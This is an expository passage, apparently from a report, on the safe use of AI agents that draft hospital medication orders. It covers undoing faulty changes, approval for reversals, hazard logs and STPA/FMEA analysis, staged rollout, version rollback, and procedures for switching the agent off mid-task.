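Faults partway through a change were the hardest to recover from. Checking first always worked in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and move on, but it never worked in the other three. In one of those, a leftover lock file blocked further changes, and in another, the check couldn't detect a half-finished upload. Agents need a way to detect half-finished changes and a permitted way to repair them. In a hospital, the repair may be a new treatment that only a clinician can order.

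With only four workflows, a single success or failure changes these rates a lot. UndoBench also measures how well agents finish a job after a fault more than how well they undo a job. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the agents had no compensating actions available, and didn't test faults that occur during compensation.

Yang and colleagues tested rollback more directly, but on a very small scale. When a user asked for a rollback, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents never did so in eight trials, largely because they had no restore function.

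### Whether a reversal needs its own approval

Suppose an agent wrongly stops a patient's blood-pressure tablets on Monday night and a pharmacist notices on Wednesday. There is a reasonable case for letting software restore the order immediately. A physician signed the original order and nobody approved the change, so restoring it returns the patient to the treatment the physician chose. Requiring approval to restore it would prolong the error and add to a queue that clinicians already struggle to review carefully. Staff may also leave small mistakes in place if undoing a change takes more effort than making it.

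The case for a new approval is that the physician based the original one on the patient's condition on Monday. By Wednesday, the patient may have an infection and low blood pressure, and the same tablets could make them collapse. The old approval is even less likely to cover compensating actions. A physician who signed for midazolam hasn't agreed to reverse it with flumazenil, which has its own risks.

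Which side is right depends on whether anything relevant has changed since the order was signed. Software can check part of this by running a restored order through the same checks as a new one, using the latest results and doses. But it can't detect a change that nobody has charted, such as a patient who has just become faint. The argument for automatic restoration is therefore strongest within minutes of the error and before anyone has acted on it.

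Requiring approval only for reversals that start a drug would be simple, but the beta-blocker is a counterexample, because stopping it can be the dangerous act. A better rule would depend on what the reversal does to the patient:

- Withdrawing an unsigned draft needs no approval.
- A nurse who suspects that an infusion is causing harm should stop it at once and call the physician, who decides what to do next.
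- Restarting a drug, giving an antidote or ending a long-term treatment needs a new decision based on the patient's current condition.

Physicians can make some of these decisions in advance. Korth and colleagues point out that a system that allows completed transactions to be undone must define the compensating transactions beforehand. Similarly, the physician who signs the switch to apixaban can also sign instructions for abandoning the switch, such as keeping the heparin running if the patient can't swallow the tablet. Advance approval removes the delay, provided the physician specifies the conditions under which it holds. If those conditions no longer apply, the software should request approval again.

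It may also be unclear who should approve the reversal. HL7 gives the example of a family doctor who prescribes a blood thinner and a surgeon who pauses it before an operation. The draft guide doesn't settle how the two should coordinate and only encourages prescribers to review all the patient's orders. The family doctor knows why the patient needs the drug, while the surgeon knows when the risk of bleeding has passed. When the surgeon orders the pause, the hospital should name the person responsible for restarting the drug.

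Whoever approves a reversal needs to see what it can't undo. TaskVM's rollback screen lists the steps the software would restore and flags those it can't automatically compensate for. Participants in a 37-person study reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM than with a chat interface, although both replayed the same outcomes. A hospital that adopted such a screen would still have to test whether physicians using it turn down reversals that would harm the patient.

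## Hazard analysis, safety cases and gradual introduction

A hospital that uses AI to prepare orders could add dozens of gates, rechecks and alerts, and each would take staff time. Clinical safety engineering provides methods for deciding which ones the system needs. Before the system goes live, and again when it changes, practitioners list the ways it could harm patients, judge how serious each one is, choose controls and collect evidence that the controls work.

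### What makers and hospitals must do

The main method for medical devices comes from ISO 14971, an international standard last revised in 2019. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of that harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

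The standard ranks safer design first among the ways of reducing a risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. Giving an AI agent no means of releasing an order is safer design, and a separate program that blocks unapproved orders is a protective measure. A notice to physicians to check every draft carefully falls under warnings and training.

Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable. The standard is written for medical devices, and some software that drafts orders is not legally a device. England has two standards that cover health IT more broadly. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their systems.

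According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, makers must manage clinical risk in proportion to the product, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. Hospitals must also have a safety officer and assess the risks of using the product in their own setting. Both keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, controls and risk ratings. They also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

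The vendor and the hospital would both need to do this work for an AI agent. The vendor can test whether the agent retries a failed request safely, but only the hospital can check whether its pharmacy system acknowledges orders and whether its nurses can see unsigned drafts.

The review explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which is less than a duty to comply. However, NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as legally required. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers.

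NHS England has not yet revised its digital clinical safety standards. It began reviewing them in December 2024, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported, and held 11 focus groups the following year. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified AI governance as a gap. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses before it revises the standards. Until then, the 2018 versions remain the reference, although NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address the risks of AI.

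### A hazard log entry for a gap in treatment

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to prepare the switch from heparin to apixaban. One entry in the hospital's hazard log is "old drug stopped, new drug not started", which could cause a clot and, in turn, a fatal stroke.

The table lists five possible causes. The controls are examples, and the last column gives the evidence the hospital would need for each added control.

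| Cause | Existing control | Added control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apixaban order never reaches the pharmacy | The nurse notices that there is no tablet | An alert if no pharmacist accepts the Task within an hour | Staff block test orders in a copy of the EHR and time the alerts |
| The agent ends the heparin order, but its apixaban request fails | The pharmacist may notice the gap | One transaction for both changes | Testers cut the connection before, during and after the request |
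| The nurse stops the pump at 18:00 although the tablet is late | The nurse's judgement | An instruction to stop only after the patient has swallowed the tablet | Nurses work through a simulated switch with a missing tablet |
| A physician pauses apixaban for a procedure and nobody restarts it | The ward round | A named person and a restart time, both set when the physician orders the pause | A monthly audit compares planned and actual restarts |
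| Staff switch the agent off halfway through | The hospital's downtime procedure | A list of unfinished changes goes to a named clinician | The hospital runs switch-off drills, including at night |

The guidance for the English standards includes a matrix that combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood to give a rating from 1 to 5. A hazard that could kill one patient has "major" severity. If its likelihood is "low" (it could happen but usually won't), the rating is 3. The hospital may accept a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical.

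With major severity, the rating is 3 whether the likelihood is "medium" or "low". To lower it to 2, the hospital has to argue that the likelihood is "very low", or close to negligible. Counting events is a hard way to support that argument. If the hospital makes ten of these switches a day and staff watch 300 of them without seeing a gap in treatment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or one patient every ten days. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 switches without a gap, or 300 days. In the first months, the argument therefore has to rest mainly on tests of the individual controls.

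Two hospitals may also mean different things by the same risk rating. Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, reports widespread confusion over the terms "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in NHS England's template. If one hospital counts the nurse's check in its initial rating and another doesn't, the two ratings aren't comparable.

The safety case is an argument built from these entries. Its main claim might be that, on one surgical ward during the day, the agent can prepare these switches with an acceptably low risk of leaving a patient without an anticoagulant. That claim depends on narrower ones, such as "someone will notice a lost apixaban order before the heparin stops". The test of the pharmacy alert supports this narrower claim only if the person who receives the alert is on duty. A reviewer should look for gaps of this kind, because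 a long document full of successful tests can still omit a step the argument depends on.

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes an approval gate for the software itself. The supplier must submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, and NHS England's safety group must sign these off before it issues a "Clinical Authority to Release".

### Hazards that arise when nothing breaks

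A hazard log is only as good as the method used to fill it. The most common method in hospitals is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a process step by step, asks how each step could fail, and scores each failure for how often it might occur, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to detect. Many teams multiply the scores:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

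A rare, deadly failure with scores of 3, 9 and 4 has a product of 108, the same as a common, mild one with scores of 9, 3 and 4. Many teams therefore set a separate threshold for severity, so that a deadly failure gets attention whatever its product.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of failure. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, explain, the analysts first define the losses to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each control action, they look for four ways in which it could be unsafe, and then for the reasons why each might happen. For the action "stop the heparin", the four might be:

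- **Missing:** the patient takes apixaban and nobody stops the pump.
- **Given when it is unsafe:** a nurse stops the pump although the pharmacy has no apixaban.
- **Given at the wrong time:** the record shows the heparin as stopped at 14:00, but the first tablet isn't due until 18:00.
- **Applied for too long:** a pause for a procedure continues after the patient should have restarted treatment.

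In the third case, nothing has broken, but the patient goes four hours without treatment. An FMEA team could find this hazard if someone thought to ask about timing, but a search for broken parts wouldn't lead them to it.

Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, describes an EHR alert that reminds clinicians to order a laboratory test for patients on a certain drug. The alert recognises the drug by an internal code. When the code changes and nobody updates the alert's rule, the alert stops appearing. Kim lists several ways this could happen without any component failing. The IT team may believe that another group has already updated the rule, or it may have been told to freeze all updates. The team may also take the absence of alerts as a sign that the rule is working. Kim's example is an exercise, not a reported incident,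 but the wrong drug codes in the VA's shared database had a similar effect on safety checks.

Most published comparisons of the two methods come from radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One of the few studies to report both examined a new form of precise radiation treatment to the head. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible explanations. Pawlicki, Brown and colleagues, in *Application of systems and control theory-based hazard analysis to radiation oncology*, report that the STPA also covered hospital management and the vendor's service work, which a list of treatment steps can easily leave out.

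Yamaguchi and Thomas give an example of such an explanation. An operator starts treatment with the wrong patient in the room, even though all the equipment works as designed. The operator asked for the patient's name, but either someone with a similar-sounding name answered "yes", or the right patient answered and another then walked in.

The study closest to a hospital's ordering systems is Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. At their clinic, staff replan a patient's radiation during the treatment session, using software from several vendors. Foote and colleagues found 496 unsafe control actions, about four for each control action in the workflow. Most came from interactions between people and software, and many arose where staff had to move information between different vendors' products. The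 most common explanations were distraction or accidental omission, rushing, and poor training.

Existing checks would probably have detected 257 of the 496 hazards, so the team concentrated on the other 239. The team's most common remedies were trained staff and review by a physicist, and automation was the least common. The workflow was already highly automated, and many of the hazards came from people not reviewing what the software had done.

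These studies show that STPA finds a kind of hazard that FMEA tends to miss, but not that it prevents more accidents. The two methods' totals aren't comparable, since one failure mode can have many explanations. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Foote and colleagues couldn't measure whether their remedies reduced errors, because treatment began during the analysis. Long lists also create work, and Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the remedies recommended in studies tend to add to a department's workload.

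A hospital can combine hazard analysis methods. In *Expanding healthcare failure mode and effect analysis*, Faiella, Parand and colleagues (2018) combine FMEA with other techniques to address its limits. For AI-proposed orders, a hospital could use FMEA for equipment, such as the pump or the link to the pharmacy, and STPA for decisions that pass between the agent, physician, pharmacist and nurse.

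Neither method finds everything in advance. Foote and colleagues describe another clinic that updated its FMEA after a year of treatments. Some of the clinic's original worries had turned out not to apply, and several unpredicted failures had occurred.

### The safety assessment of the AI Clinician

Researchers in Britain have applied this kind of analysis to the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Through reinforcement learning, it learned from past patients' records which doses tended to lead to a reward, in this case survival.

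In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and Gordon (2022) defined four clinical hazards from expert opinion and published research. Each was a dose that clearly didn't suit the patient's condition, such as too little vasopressor for someone with dangerously low blood pressure. They turned each hazard into a scenario that software could recognise in patient data, then used American intensive-care records to compare the AI's recommendations with what the clinicians had done.

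The AI made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The team then retrained the AI with a penalty for hazardous choices. The new version was safer and performed no worse overall. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the penalty led the AI to a different treatment strategy that was still appropriate.

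The method is easy to copy because it turns a vague aim, "the AI should be safe", into situations that a program can count. The comparison with clinicians is less certain because a physician may have had a good reason, missing from the record, for a dose that appears hazardous, although the team selected its data to limit this problem. The retrained version did better on the hazards it had been penalised for, but this is little evidence of how it would handle hazards outside the four. Because the patients had already been treated, the test couldn't show what would have happened to them on the AI's doses.

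The assessment also did not establish what a physician would do with an unsafe recommendation. Members of the same research group later studied this in the bedside sepsis simulations. The University of York described deployment and evaluation as the next stage of its assurance method. None of this work tested software that writes orders. The AI Clinician recommends a dose, so the hazards of sending, changing and cancelling an order would need their own scenarios.

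### Introducing the software gradually

Analysis beforehand will miss some hazards, so a hospital should limit how many patients they can affect, which it can do by introducing the software in stages. These stages apply to the whole product over weeks or months and are separate from the steps of one patient's treatment.

The first stage is silent running, in which the software reads live patient data and drafts orders but stores them where no clinician can see them. Pharmacists or physicians later compare a sample of these drafts with what the patients' own clinicians ordered. A difference doesn't prove that the software was wrong, so someone has to judge each difference.

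The next stages expose more patients to the software. The tests in the table are examples.

| Stage | What the software does | What the hospital learns | Example test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Writes drafts that no clinician sees | How often drafts are wrong, and in what way | Pharmacists find no life-threatening error in 1,000 drafts |
| Limited release | Drafts low-risk orders on one ward on weekdays; a physician signs each one | Whether physicians catch errors and whether orders reach the pharmacy | Physicians stop at least 80% of planted errors in a copy of the EHR, and staff can account for every unfinished change |
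| Wider release | Adds wards, nights and riskier orders, one at a time | Whether the results hold with fewer staff and sicker patients | The software passes the same tests in each new setting |

If the first test finds no life-threatening error in 1,000 drafts, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At 200 drafts a day, that would be about four such errors a week, and the hospital would be relying on physicians and pharmacists to stop them.

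Silent running also can't test for automation bias, lost messages or duplicate orders, because nobody acts on the agent's drafts. It works poorly for treatment with several steps. If the agent would have ordered potassium and a repeat blood test but the physician ordered neither, the agent never gets the result it needed for its next decision. Only the first decision in each case is a fair test, unless the hospital also runs the agent on simulated patients.

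The hospital should decide before launch what would make it suspend the software. Some events should lead to suspension after a single case, such as an order released without the required approval, a write to the wrong patient's record, or a patient left between two treatments because of the software. The hospital also has to name a person who can suspend the software without waiting for a committee. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) argues that health systems need governance structures that define who owns the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life.

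Gradual changes are harder to detect. Suppose 0.5% of drafts have a serious error and an update doubles the rate to 1%. In a review of 1,000 drafts, the hospital would expect five errors before the update and ten after it. If the hospital suspends the software whenever a review finds ten or more errors, it will suspend a version with the original 0.5% rate about 3% of the time but catch the worse version only about 54% of the time. A more efficient test is to run the old and new versions silently on the same patients and review only the drafts that differ.

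### Returning to an earlier version

If an update makes the software worse, the hospital may want to roll the software back to the previous version. This doesn't undo any orders, so those that the faulty version drafted and physicians signed stay active until someone reviews them.

To find those orders, the hospital needs to know which version wrote each one. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), one of the US government's SAFER Guides to EHR safety, recommends logging the version, time, patient, responsible clinician, input data and output for each use of an AI system. Adding the identifier of the resulting order, which the guide doesn't list, would save staff from having to match drafts to orders by patient and time.

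A version includes the language model, its instructions, the fixed rules, the drug list and the links to other systems, all of which affect what the model drafts. Restoring an old drug list could cause the problem in Kim's example, since codes may have changed and some checks would no longer recognise certain drugs. The hospital therefore has to test the older version against current data before relying on it. It should also confirm that the vendor can still supply that version, because a vendor that hosts its own model may have withdrawn it.

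Sometimes no earlier version of the software is safe to restore. The fault may have been there from the start, or the old version may have a security flaw that the update fixed. The hospital then has to switch the software off.

### What American guidance covers

The SAFER Guides, which American hospitals use to assess themselves, are one of their two main sources of general advice. The 2025 revision added a practice on AI. It recommends that hospitals test an AI system on local data before routine use and at intervals afterwards, and keep an inventory of the systems in use. It also recommends that clinicians sign a form confirming that they understand a tool's risks before they get access to it. ONC suggests that small organisations wait for better evidence.

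Hospitals don't have to follow this practice exactly, and ONC rates the strength of its AI recommendation as "medium". ONC marks a separate practice on delegation as "required". That practice covers who may enter orders on a clinician's behalf, and calls for written procedures, proof of competence and access limited by role. These would be sensible rules for an AI agent, but ONC wrote them for staff. They refer to licensing bodies, mentors and supervision, and include no method for establishing that software is competent to enter an order.

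The second source is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the coalition includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, privacy and staff training. It recommends checking tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients. It also asks hospitals and vendors to agree on how the vendor will tell the hospital about model updates, so that the hospital can run an extra check.

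The guidance treats a sharp fall in performance after an update as a safety event. It encourages hospitals to report such events confidentially to an independent body. Both this reporting and the certification that the Joint Commission plans to build on the guidance are voluntary. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that it remains unclear in the United States who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong.

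Both documents mostly concern tools that produce information for a person to act on. ONC says that people should review AI recommendations before these reach patients. But neither document sets out what an agent may write to the record, how it should handle a request that times out, or who should finish a treatment change it leaves incomplete. The Joint Commission guidance doesn't mention silent running or switching a tool off. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, summarise a longer guide that does include a pilot stage and a later decision on whether to "maintain, refine or sunset" a system. Retiring a product over several months is much easier than stopping it urgently overnight.

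England's standards have a similar gap, although their general method can still be applied to an agent. A safety officer can list a duplicate order or an abandoned switch as a hazard, but has to think of it without help from the standards.

### Orders in progress when the software stops

ONC says hospitals must give everyone in their IT department clear written instructions and the authority to turn off an AI system at any hour. Hospitals must also have a procedure for work that has come to depend on the system. ONC's AI practice doesn't cover orders already in progress. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes fail-safe requirements among its controls for AI that hospitals buy from other companies.

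An IT worker who switches off a faulty agent at night is unlikely to know that it was halfway through changing a patient's anticoagulant. Requiring a clinician's permission before the shutdown would leave the faulty agent running longer. It is safer to let the IT worker act at once and have another program send the unfinished work to clinicians. That program has to run separately from the agent, or it will stop when the agent does.

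The right response depends on how far each order has got.

| State when the software stops | Safe default | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned draft | Nobody can sign it until a clinician has checked it again | The physician, who can write a new order |
| Signed but not released | Hold it and alert the physician at once | The physician, who releases or cancels it |
| Active order | Continue it | The nurse and pharmacist, who also take over any monitoring the software was doing |
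| Opt-out order waiting to take effect | Stop the countdown | The clinician who received the notice |
| Treatment change that is partly complete | Check the patient and the equipment before doing anything else | The physician and nurse named in the plan |

None of these defaults is safe for every patient. Holding a signed order could delay an urgent antibiotic, so the alert has to go to someone who will answer within minutes. If the fault may have affected active orders, continuing them all isn't safe either, and the hospital needs the log to identify which ones a clinician should review first.

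Good staging makes a shutdown less dangerous. In the heparin switch, the nurse can finish the bedside steps without the agent, and a physician can then update the orders by hand.

A system that adjusts treatment continuously is harder to stop. If a hospital switches off a closed-loop insulin system, the patient still needs insulin, so either the pump must continue at a safe fixed rate or a nurse with a dosing plan must take over. The hospital should write that plan when it approves the system, since staff won't have time to write one during a fault.

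Turning off the agent also doesn't cancel requests it has already sent, and a delayed request could duplicate an order that a physician has since entered by hand. The hospital should block the agent's access at the record system, and someone should check for late requests before declaring the shutdown complete.

When the agent comes back online, it should treat its old plans as closed, read the record again and submit anything still needed as a new draft. Staff may have finished the heparin switch by hand, or the patient may have started bleeding.
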